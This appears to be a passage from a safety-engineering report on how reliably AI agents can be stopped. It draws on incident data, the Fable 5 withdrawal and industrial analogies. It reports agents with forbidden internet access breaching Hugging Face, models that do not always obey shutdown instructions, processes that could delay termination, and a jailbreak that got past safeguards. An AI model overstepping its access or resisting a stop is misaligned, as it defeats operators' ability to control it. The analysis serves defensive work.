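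Newer American launch rules require more reliability when a failure would do more harm. Guidance in the Federal Register (2025) calls for a "highly reliable" system if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties in areas outside the operator's control. A reduced-reliability system is enough if the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01. An AI operator could likewise accept a few dozen successful tests for an agent that drafts emails and require thousands for one that moves large sums of money.

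Ordinary drills fall far short of these numbers. A company that runs one drill a month for a year without a failure can claim only about 78% reliability with 95% confidence. An hourly automated test of credential revocation would reach 2,995 successes in about four months. Operators can't cut power to a data centre every hour to test the measure, and at one full test a year, even the 29 successes for SIL 1 would take 29 years. For the broadest measures, they have to rely mainly on evidence about the parts, such as individual breakers.

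### Why drills on today's model say little about tomorrow's

The calculation assumes the tests resemble the emergency. Two breakers from the same production line are nearly the same device, but a developer may replace its model within months, and the new model may work faster or start helper agents where the old one did not. So a company can't count successful tests on the old model as successes for the new one.

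The same model behaves differently in different software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it. Using the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. A drill in the production setting could therefore have badly understated how readily the same model would do this in a bare test environment. OpenAI also found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during a single training run, so an early version of a model may be a poor guide to a later one.

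Axios reported that automated monitoring misses some of the misbehaviour it is meant to catch. The share it misses may change with the model, so estimates of detection rates also need fresh evidence.

Other results do carry over, because they depend on equipment, contracts or people.

| What the drill tests | Does the result carry over to a new model? |
|---|---|
| Breakers cut power to the machines | Yes, until somebody changes the equipment |
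| The bank rejects a revoked credential | Yes, until the bank or the company changes its systems |
| Staff answer an alarm and order a stop | Mostly, though a faster agent leaves them less time |
| A halt reaches every helper agent | Partly, because a new model may start helpers differently |
| Monitoring notices misbehaviour | No |
| The model obeys an instruction to stop | No |

A company can keep a running count for the first two rows, but it should reset the count for the last two whenever it changes the model, the harness or the standing instructions.

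### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules, had the language models code the other 1,400, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each read a summary and up to eight reports on every incident, without seeing the other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements by his own judgement or by rules he had registered beforehand. Most of the remaining doubtful cases went against his thesis, and deciding them the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

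Perez counts an incident as stopped only if something interrupted the system before the harm was complete. A security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. He does count Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay, which the company took offline within a day after it began producing racist posts.

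Of the 241 stops, private organisations such as developers made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and infrastructure providers 34. The remaining 32 came from technical cut-offs inside the system, so literal kill switches ended fewer than 3% of all incidents.

Perez's 80% describes reported incidents, so it can't be used as a probability of failure on demand or to estimate any link in the chain. Suppose that stop measures work in 900 out of 1,000 emergencies, and that the press reports 2% of the successes and 80% of the failures. A database of those reports would contain 18 successes and 80 failures, so 82% of its incidents would show no stop, even though the measures failed in only 10% of emergencies. Perez acknowledges that quiet successes are less likely to enter the record, but notes that the database includes some near harms.

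The study is more useful for showing where stops are missing. In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop was used, one was available, which points to a failure to notice or to decide. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but absent. Perez sorted these by whether they lacked either a legal or institutional power, or a technical means. The table groups the same 632 incidents in two ways.

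| Group | Power missing | Technical means missing | Share missing a power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row matters most for an operator of agents, and it is based on 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked technical means, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. We can't conclude much about an agent that pays invoices from six incidents.

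The overall split between legal and technical gaps also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez defined harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases where a power was missing. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. When Perez reclassified only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement, the legal share was 68%.

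The models that coded the incidents agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. When Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he corrected five. The finding that nobody stopped most of the reported systems still holds, but the more detailed breakdowns are much less reliable.

Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether this is because people watch autonomous systems more warily or because those systems are more dangerous. The models' judgements of autonomy were also among their least reliable. Models do not always comply with shutdown instructions, but he found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped.

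### The Hugging Face incident, link by link

The July 2026 incident shows how a chain can fail at several links. An internal OpenAI team noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but nobody ordered a stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff investigated the alert and concluded that the evaluation did not need to stop. It is hard to judge that decision without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

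Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the intrusion itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the first action at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team cut network access. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still did not know which model was behind the attack. It said it had since improved its alerting so that a severe signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

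OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The attack was therefore traced to its source a week after the agents' last action and four days after the public disclosure. If Hugging Face had waited for the agents' operator to act, the intrusion could have lasted a week longer.

Shutting down every copy took even longer. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that all work involving the model's family had shut down. On July 29, it found one more version running and shut it down. OpenAI was searching its own infrastructure and had strong reason to be thorough, so other operators should not assume their first list of copies is complete.

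OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company's own retrospective test. OpenAI also says that it used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. If those improvements went into the monitor it tested, the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident.

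Coverage matters as much as accuracy. OpenAI had monitors of this type in May and June, but they did not run on the evaluations involved. A monitor that detects 90% of problems in the activity it covers, but covers only half of the activity, detects 45% overall. An earlier page would have completed only the first link, which is alerting people. Someone would still have had to stop the evaluation, and when an alert reached people on June 27, they let it continue.

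## Estimating the harm each measure does

The quickest way to catch more dangerous episodes is to make the monitoring more sensitive, but this also stops the agent more often when nothing is wrong. Every stop does some harm, even a false alarm that staff clear up in an hour. The company with the payment agent has to estimate that harm to decide how sensitive the monitoring should be and which measure it should trigger.

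### Four costs of a stop

Even a justified stop does collateral harm. Halting the payment agent to block a forged invoice also delays payment of genuine ones, and suppliers may charge late fees. The company accepts this because the stop prevents a larger loss.

A spurious activation does the same harm as a justified one and prevents nothing. It can also make later stops less likely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from other industries to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. In one of its scenarios, a false alarm erodes trust, and people become less willing to order or obey the next justified stop. In the previous section's invented example, the company stopped its agent in 45.6% of dangerous episodes when staff acted on 80% of those they noticed. If false alarms lowered that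 80% to 50%, the company would stop the agent in only 28.5%.

A stop can also destroy evidence and leave work unfinished. Cutting power to the harness's server erases everything in its memory, so investigators may never learn why the agent accepted the forged invoices.

The fourth harm is that someone can trigger a stop maliciously. An attacker who discovers that an oddly formatted invoice halts the agent can send one every morning. Past false alarms are a poor guide to how often this will happen, because the attacker chooses how many to send and when, such as the day before wages are due. The company can require a password or a second person's approval for manual stops, but that also slows honest staff in an emergency.

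### A year of stops

The expected cost of a stop measure over a year is

yearly cost = (justified stops × cost of each) + (spurious stops × cost of each)

Lost evidence and unfinished work belong in both figures for the cost of each stop. Malicious triggers count as spurious stops.

Suppose forged invoices get past the payment agent four times a year and cost £20,000 each time. The company installs a program that halts the agent whenever an invoice looks unusual. An unnecessary halt costs £1,000 in staff time and late fees, and a justified one costs £1,500 because staff also have to save records and trace payments. The table compares two settings of the program with having no automatic stop.

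| Setting | Justified stops | Spurious stops | Cost of the stops | Loss from missed forgeries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic stop | 0 | 0 | £0 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | £14,500 | £20,000 | £34,500 |
| Very sensitive | 4 | 150 | £156,000 | £0 | £156,000 |

The very sensitive setting catches every forgery, but it costs £156,000 to prevent £80,000 of losses. It catches one more forgery than the moderate setting and causes 140 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if each forgery cost more than £141,500.

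The company could also keep the sensitive setting and make the stop narrower. If the program held back only the suspicious invoice and a clerk could clear each false alarm for £20, the 150 false alarms would cost £3,000. Including the four justified stops, the total would be £9,000, making this the cheapest option. An attacker who sent odd invoices every morning would also achieve much less. Sensitive automatic triggers therefore suit measures that affect very little, while stopping a whole company or data centre needs much stronger evidence.

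The formula works well for frequent, modest losses. It helps much less with a rare catastrophe, because the answer then depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards for a similar reason. They argue that estimating severity and likelihood requires operational data that AI developers do not publish, and that estimates from public documents alone would seem more precise than they are.

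### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

The damage a stop does to unfinished work depends on how abruptly it takes effect. For machines, IEC 60204-1, the international standard for their electrical equipment, defines three stop categories according to what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the parts that make the machine move.

| Category | On a machine | For the payment agent | Main risk |
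|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | End the harness's process or revoke its credentials at once, whatever the agent is doing | Half-finished work |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then remove power | Let the harness complete or reverse the current payment and save its records, then end the process and revoke the credentials | The agent can act during the delay |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Let the harness complete the current payment, then refuse further requests while the process and credentials remain in place | The agent can start again without anyone restoring its access |

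If the agent is making forty payments, a stop might come when the bank has accepted the seventeenth but the agent has recorded only sixteen in the ledger. A category 0 stop at this moment leaves the ledger wrong, and if staff restart the agent from the ledger, it may make the seventeenth payment twice. In a category 1 stop, the harness waits for the bank's confirmation, records the payment, closes the ledger and then shuts down. A category 2 stop leaves the agent paused after the seventeenth payment, so staff can examine what it was doing and let it continue with the eighteenth.

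Carlucci and colleagues describe two ways that stopping an agent abruptly can do damage. The agent may have removed something it hasn't yet replaced, such as a supplier's old bank details. It may also hold a lock, which gives one program exclusive use of a file or database, and if it never releases the lock, other programs may fail in turn. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and group them into a shorter list, so these are plausible failures to check for, not recorded incidents.

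A controlled stop has its own dangers, including two of the scenarios on the list. A process can delay its termination indefinitely if the stop needs its cooperation, or it can detect the stop signal and act before the stop takes effect. The harness, not the model, should therefore carry out the controlled stop, and a category 0 stop should follow automatically after a deadline. Kubernetes's thirty-second grace period works this way.

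IEC 60204-1 permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The same rule makes sense for an agent that may be acting against its operator, because a single command can resume a paused agent whose credentials still work. Category 2 is better suited to pausing for a doubtful invoice or a routine check, when nobody suspects the agent.

The standard's focus on actuators is also useful because an agent's tools and credentials are the closest equivalent to a machine's motors. Revoking every credential and closing the network at once is a category 0 stop in this sense, even though the harness keeps running and investigators can still examine its memory. Cutting the server's power also stops the agent but destroys that evidence. An isolated agent may still be able to alter records on its own machine, so the company should continually copy its logs somewhere the agent cannot write.

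A company can prepare its systems so that an abrupt (category 0) stop leaves much less to repair. It can give each payment a unique reference so that the bank rejects duplicates, and have the agent write new records before it deletes old ones.

### When other services depend on the model

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Perez observes that such laws rarely specify what counts as a safe state. Standing still is usually safe for a machine with nobody inside it, but if other services rely on a model, the safety of stopping it also depends on what those services do once it stops responding.

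A hospital might use a model to sort patients' messages by urgency. If the model stops and the messages wait in a queue, an urgent one may go unread. The hospital is in a safe state only if the messages go to nurses who have time to read them. If a bank's fraud-screening model stops, the bank has to choose between letting every payment through, which helps thieves, and holding every payment, which soon leaves people without wages. Other software that relies on a model to flag unsafe changes might treat the absence of a flag as approval.

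The harm a stop does also depends on how long it lasts, so an estimate needs to specify a duration. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent registers new clients, runs compliance checks and sends out contracts. The practice might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. Chemical plants avoid some of the harm of a stop by shutting down equipment in a planned order, but a model's provider rarely knows what its customers have connected to the model.

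One of the eight hazards Carlucci and colleagues identify is a deployment whose dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown. They derive three constraints from it. Developers must not create such dependencies. If one arises, they must detect it and restore the ability to shut the AI system down before the system continues any work that affects safety. If the system has already caused losses because nobody could shut it down, developers must stop it by other means, such as cutting its network or revoking its credentials, and remove the dependency before redeploying the system.

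The constraints concern a developer's own internal systems, but they can be applied to the hospital. If no nurses are available to take over the messages, the hospital has broken the first constraint. Under the second, it should arrange cover before it lets the model sort any more messages. The third is harder to follow safely, because revoking the model's credentials stops the model but leaves patients' messages waiting. An operator who may need a blunt measure therefore has to arrange the fallback in advance.

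Providers have little financial reason to count these costs, since their customers bear most of them. The Mondaq article quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which allow the company to suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude its liability for any resulting losses. A provider or government that ranks stop measures should add the customers' losses to its own. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are at greater risk from a shutdown because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

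Many companies could not supply good figures for this harm, because a company that has never tried to stop its AI agent is unlikely to know what else would stop with it. ITPro reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

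The events of June 2026 show how much a coarse stop can affect. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

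Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

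The models were still available when the 90 minutes ran out. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Officials had warned Anthropic that the order was coming, but it took effect immediately, with no transition period. Anthropic took between four and five hours to comply, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

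The order also affected people in the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, according to the law firm Steptoe. Under that rule, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

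Better nationality checks might not have kept the models online. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is accurate, the government used a rule about foreigners to get the models withdrawn completely, and a system for checking nationality would have worked against that aim.

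#### The damage

Anthropic apologised to customers but did not estimate their losses. The website The State of AI reports that running sessions ended in errors and new requests went to a weaker model, so many customers would still have had a working but poorer service. The research firm Twimbit argues that the immediate damage was limited because most companies had not built anything serious on Fable 5 in the three days it was available.

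That explanation is plausible, and it agrees with an earlier observation by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023). They noted in *Deployment corrections* that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other services depended on them. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as this dependence grew. The same order against a model that businesses had used for a year would probably have done far more harm.

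The restrictions also harmed security teams. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that almost 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. They wrote that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders" and created market uncertainty, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The harm from vulnerabilities that defenders might have found and fixed in those weeks is hard to estimate, but a total that leaves it out will be too low.

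#### The dispute over whether it was justified

The government feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for cyberattacks. Concern about unauthorised Chinese access also reportedly contributed to the decision (Nolan, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself. An administration official said that other models were not comparable threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

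Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent statutory process. It argued that withdrawing models over such jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases.

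Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the response was out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

The two sides were partly judging different dangers. Withdrawing Fable 5 achieved little if the only danger was what the jailbreak had revealed, because attackers could get the same help from models that remained available. But even a minor failure of the safeguards was a warning if the danger included everything the model could do without them. The government has not published evidence that the jailbreak could unlock the more dangerous capabilities, so its case is weaker on the public evidence. Anyone using the yearly formula would still have to decide whether to count June 12 as a justified stop or a spurious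 one.

The case also shows that an outsider's report can trigger a very large stop in about a day. Axios offers no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. But a competitor with worse motives could try the same thing, so there is good reason for an independent party to test such a report before anyone acts on it. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the government has not released the results.

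#### The return in stages

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the jailbreak. According to the US official, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency rejected its first changes as inadequate. Anthropic says the classifier it eventually trained blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

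On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Some of the harm remained after that, as Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

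The limited return of Mythos 5 suggests that the cutoff could have been less harmful from the start. Anthropic had released the model only to selected partners, so it presumably knew which organisations were using it. If the government had approved a list of essential defenders on June 12, they could have kept access during the two weeks they went without it. But there was no time to agree on such a list that Friday afternoon.

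### Restricting a model without withdrawing it

O'Brien and colleagues had proposed alternatives to full withdrawal three years earlier. They used the term "deployment corrections" for actions a developer can take when a model proves dangerous after release, and sorted them into five groups. The last column of the table shows the harm each group does to legitimate users.

| Correction | Examples | What legitimate users lose |
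|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular accounts, or admit only approved customers | All access, for those shut out |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Speed and volume |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs, or shorten the text the model can consider at once | Some functions |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or remove tools such as web browsing | Some applications |
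| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Everything |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, people use agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores an earlier limit on prompts per hour, which makes such agents much less useful, but exempts customers it had already approved, such as emergency services and energy companies. It offers to help other safety-critical customers switch to a different system. The company can do this only because it has identified many of those customers in advance. O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to state in their contracts that access may be restricted, so that customers know to prepare.

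Anthropic's June 2026 classifier is a restriction on capabilities. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A false alarm gives one user a weaker answer, whereas the withdrawal deprived every user of the model. A temporary filter on all requests about software vulnerabilities might have contained the reported jailbreak on June 12 with far less harm. However, it would also have hindered defenders, and it would not have satisfied the directive, which banned people rather than requests.

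Graded measures are not always enough. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers develop new jailbreaks faster than a company can block them, and its model starts giving instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers but concludes that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. The paper also acknowledges that its restrictions are largely unenforceable on models whose weights anyone can download.

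Choosing between these corrections requires a measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on added capability, since weaker models could do the same. It might score high on ease of use, since it involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The proposal is still a draft and does not yet specify how to weigh the scores against each other. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model also has a financial reason to score them low.

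## Checking that the fallbacks do not fail together

The company with the payment agent can halt the agent's harness or revoke its credential at the bank. But if staff reach both systems through the same company login, an outage of the login service prevents them from using either measure.

When a single cause disables several fallbacks at once, the result is a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures matter because they can undo the benefit of having a spare. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem, starting with a guideline in 1975.

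### Multiplying the layers

Process plants calculate the combined effect of several protections with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, date its general use from the publication of a textbook in 2001. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event starts and multiplies that by the probability that each layer of protection fails:

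frequency of harm = frequency of starting event × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

Suppose forged invoices fool the payment agent four times a year. A program that halts the agent when an invoice looks unusual misses one forgery in four. A clerk also phones the supplier before any payment to a new account, and this check misses one forgery in ten. The company then loses money 4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.

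That answer is right only if the clerk's mistakes are independent of the program's. Suppose a forger first alters the supplier's details in the company's records. The program compares the invoice with those records and the clerk takes the phone number from them, so both may approve the payment. If the clerk misses half of the forgeries that the program misses, the company loses money 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5 times a year, or once every two years.

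LOPA therefore has rules about what an analyst may count as a layer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) gives three conditions, which apply to the payment agent as follows:

- **Independent** of the starting event and of the other layers. An instruction to stop doesn't count if the starting event is that the model has begun to ignore instructions.
- **Effective** when it works as designed. Revoking a credential doesn't count against a payment that clears in ten minutes if the agent's token lasts fifteen.
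- **Auditable**, so that somebody can check its performance. A provider's promise that it can cut off the agent doesn't count if the company has no test or record of it.

The Board adds that training and procedures are important safeguards but may not qualify, because a lapse in them can start the accident. The consultancy Primatech points out that the same measure can also qualify in one scenario and not in another. Halting the harness is a layer against forged invoices, but not against an agent that has rewritten its harness. An operator therefore has to count its layers separately for each kind of danger.

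Even when analysts follow the rules, the result is rough. Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* describes it as an order-of-magnitude approximation, so the company should read "once in ten years" as closer to ten years than to one or a hundred.

### The beta factor

LOPA multiplies the measures' failure probabilities, which works when the measures share nothing important. The beta-factor model estimates the effect of a shared cause of failure. Beta (β) is the fraction of a measure's failures that come from that cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of documentation for engineering software, calls the model the most basic of its kind. The model assumes that every measure in the group fails whenever the shared cause occurs.

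Suppose two measures each fail once in 100 demands (p = 0.01), and 10% of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1).

1. The shared cause defeats both measures with probability β × p = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
2. Each measure fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β) × p = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Both do so at once with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
3. The total is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925.

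Without a shared cause, the probability that both measures fail would be 1 in 10,000. The shared cause is responsible for a tenth of each measure's failures, but for more than nine-tenths of the cases where both fail. The table gives the results for other values of β and for three measures in the same group.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two measures both fail | Three measures all fail |
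|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If 10% of failures come from a shared weakness, adding a third measure with that weakness barely lowers the chance that all of them fail together, from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999. A third measure that fails just as often but shares no weakness with the first two would lower it to about 1 in 92,500. An operator with two software measures behind one login should therefore first look for a third measure that doesn't need that login.

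β is hard to estimate. If a company saw its first measure fail 20 times and found the second one broken on two of those occasions, its best estimate of β would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. If the first measure fails once in 100 tests, it would take about 2,000 tests to see 20 failures. Few AI operators will have that much evidence, so they should try a range of values for β.

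They can often do better by finding the part that both measures share and estimating its reliability directly. If both need a login service that is down 0.5% of the time, both will fail in at least 1 in 200 emergencies, however good they are otherwise. The true failure rate could be higher, because an emergency may cause the outage. For example, a runaway agent that starts thousands of helpers could overload the control plane that staff need to stop them.

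### Two ways to shut down a CANDU reactor

Canada requires every power reactor licensed for construction after January 1, 1977 to have two complete, independent shutdown systems unless the regulator approves something else, according to a Canadian standard listed by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering documents.

A reactor stops when something absorbs enough of the neutrons that keep its chain reaction going. The Canadian CANDU design has two systems for doing this. The first drops 26 or 28 absorbing rods into the core, according to the textbook chapter *Safety Systems*. The second injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the heavy water around the fuel channels. A bent guide tube might stop a rod but not the liquid, and a blocked pipe would not affect the rods. Designers also keep the two systems separate from each other and from the equipment that runs the reactor day to day.

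Each system has an unavailability target of less than 0.001, or under nine hours a year. If the two were independent and just met the target, both would be unavailable one-millionth of the time. If only 1% of each system's unavailability came from a shared cause, that fraction would rise to about 1 in 91,000. The systems therefore need to be physically different as well as individually reliable, so that one cause is less likely to disable both. These are design targets, so they don't prove that the reactors perform this well.

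An earlier Canadian shutdown method was to drain the heavy water from the reactor. *Safety Systems* describes it as highly reliable but somewhat slow, and notes that it removed water operators could have used in an emergency. Shutting down the reactor this way could therefore take away another protection.

Two copies of the payment agent's halt script can fail from the same bug even if they run on different servers, much as two sets of control rods in a reactor can share a design fault. Halting the harness and telephoning the bank to freeze the agent's account are less likely to fail together because they work by different means, as control rods and injected neutron poison do.

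### The breakers at Salem

The Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey had two trip breakers, switches on the power supply that held up its control rods. They were wired in series, so opening either one would drop the rods into the core. On February 22, 1983, during startup at 20% power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did.

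Operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that investigators concentrated on the manual shutdown and missed that the breakers had failed. Three days later, at 12% power, both breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down.

At the Salem nuclear plant, the same part had stuck in both breakers. Each breaker had two mechanisms that could open it. One released a latch when its coil lost power, and the other opened the breaker when its coil received power. The automatic system used only the first, whose latch had jammed. The manual control used both, so it still worked. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The second breaker gave little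 protection against this because it was the same kind of device with the same kind of worn part.

In the NRC's model of the plant, the first breaker fails in 0.15% of demands, but when it has failed, the second fails 19% of the time. Both therefore fail about once in 3,500 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in 440,000 demands.

Engineers had some warning. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes earlier reports of similar failures in only one breaker of a pair, and each was evidence about the other breaker's reliability. After Salem, the NRC required plants of this type to connect the automatic system to the second mechanism as well, and all plants to test their different trip mechanisms independently.

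An AI operator could easily repeat the mistake of February 22. If staff send a halt command and revoke a credential in the same minute, the agent may stop even if the halt command did nothing, and staff may not notice the failure. After every real stop, staff should check the logs for each measure to see which ones worked.

### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing eleven people. The rig's blowout preventer, a stack of seals and cutting blades for closing the well, sat on the seabed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reconstructed what the preventer's parts did that night.

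The crew first closed a rubber seal around the drill pipe, but the seal leaked. At about 9:47 p.m. they closed a stronger seal, called a pipe ram, and the flow stopped. But gas already above the seal kept rising, and the first explosions came two minutes later. A crew member then pressed the emergency button that should have cut the pipe, sealed the well and released the rig. Nothing indicates that it worked. The explosion had probably severed the lines between the rig and the seabed.

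An automatic backup was designed to trigger when the rig's power, communications and hydraulic pressure were all lost. It had two control units, either of which could close the blades. In one unit, faulty wiring had drained the battery. In the other, miswiring made a valve's two coils work against each other. This second unit probably worked anyway, because one coil's battery was also flat, leaving the other coil to open the valve alone.

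The blades closed but didn't seal the well. The drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside them, so they punctured it without cutting it through. The Board concluded that closing the pipe ram most likely caused the buckling, by leaving much higher pressure inside the pipe than outside. Earlier investigators blamed forces along the pipe or the flow from the well, and the Board could not rule out every alternative. If the Board is right, closing the pipe ram, which had briefly stopped the flow, also caused the last resort to fail.

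AI operators can also block one measure by using another first. If an administrator closes the agent's network connection first, the command to halt the harness may no longer reach the machine, and the agent can go on changing local files. Staff should therefore practise their measures in the order they would use them in.

Routine tests had not found the wiring faults. Crews tested the blades every week at low pressure, but the emergency system used high pressure through a different valve, the one with the crossed wires. The Board also criticised the industry's test of the whole backup system, because that test would pass if either control unit worked. The manufacturer's factory test checked each unit's two computers separately and would have caught both faults. A company that tests its stop measures by triggering them all at once has the same problem as the industry's test, because the agent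 may halt even if only one measure works.

### A checklist for AI systems

To find components that may fail together, the NRC looks for similarities in their mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The table applies a similar check to the measures that stop an AI agent.

| Shared dependency | What can fail together | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Job stops, firewall changes and any harness halt that staff send from the same console | Block access to the console and try every measure |
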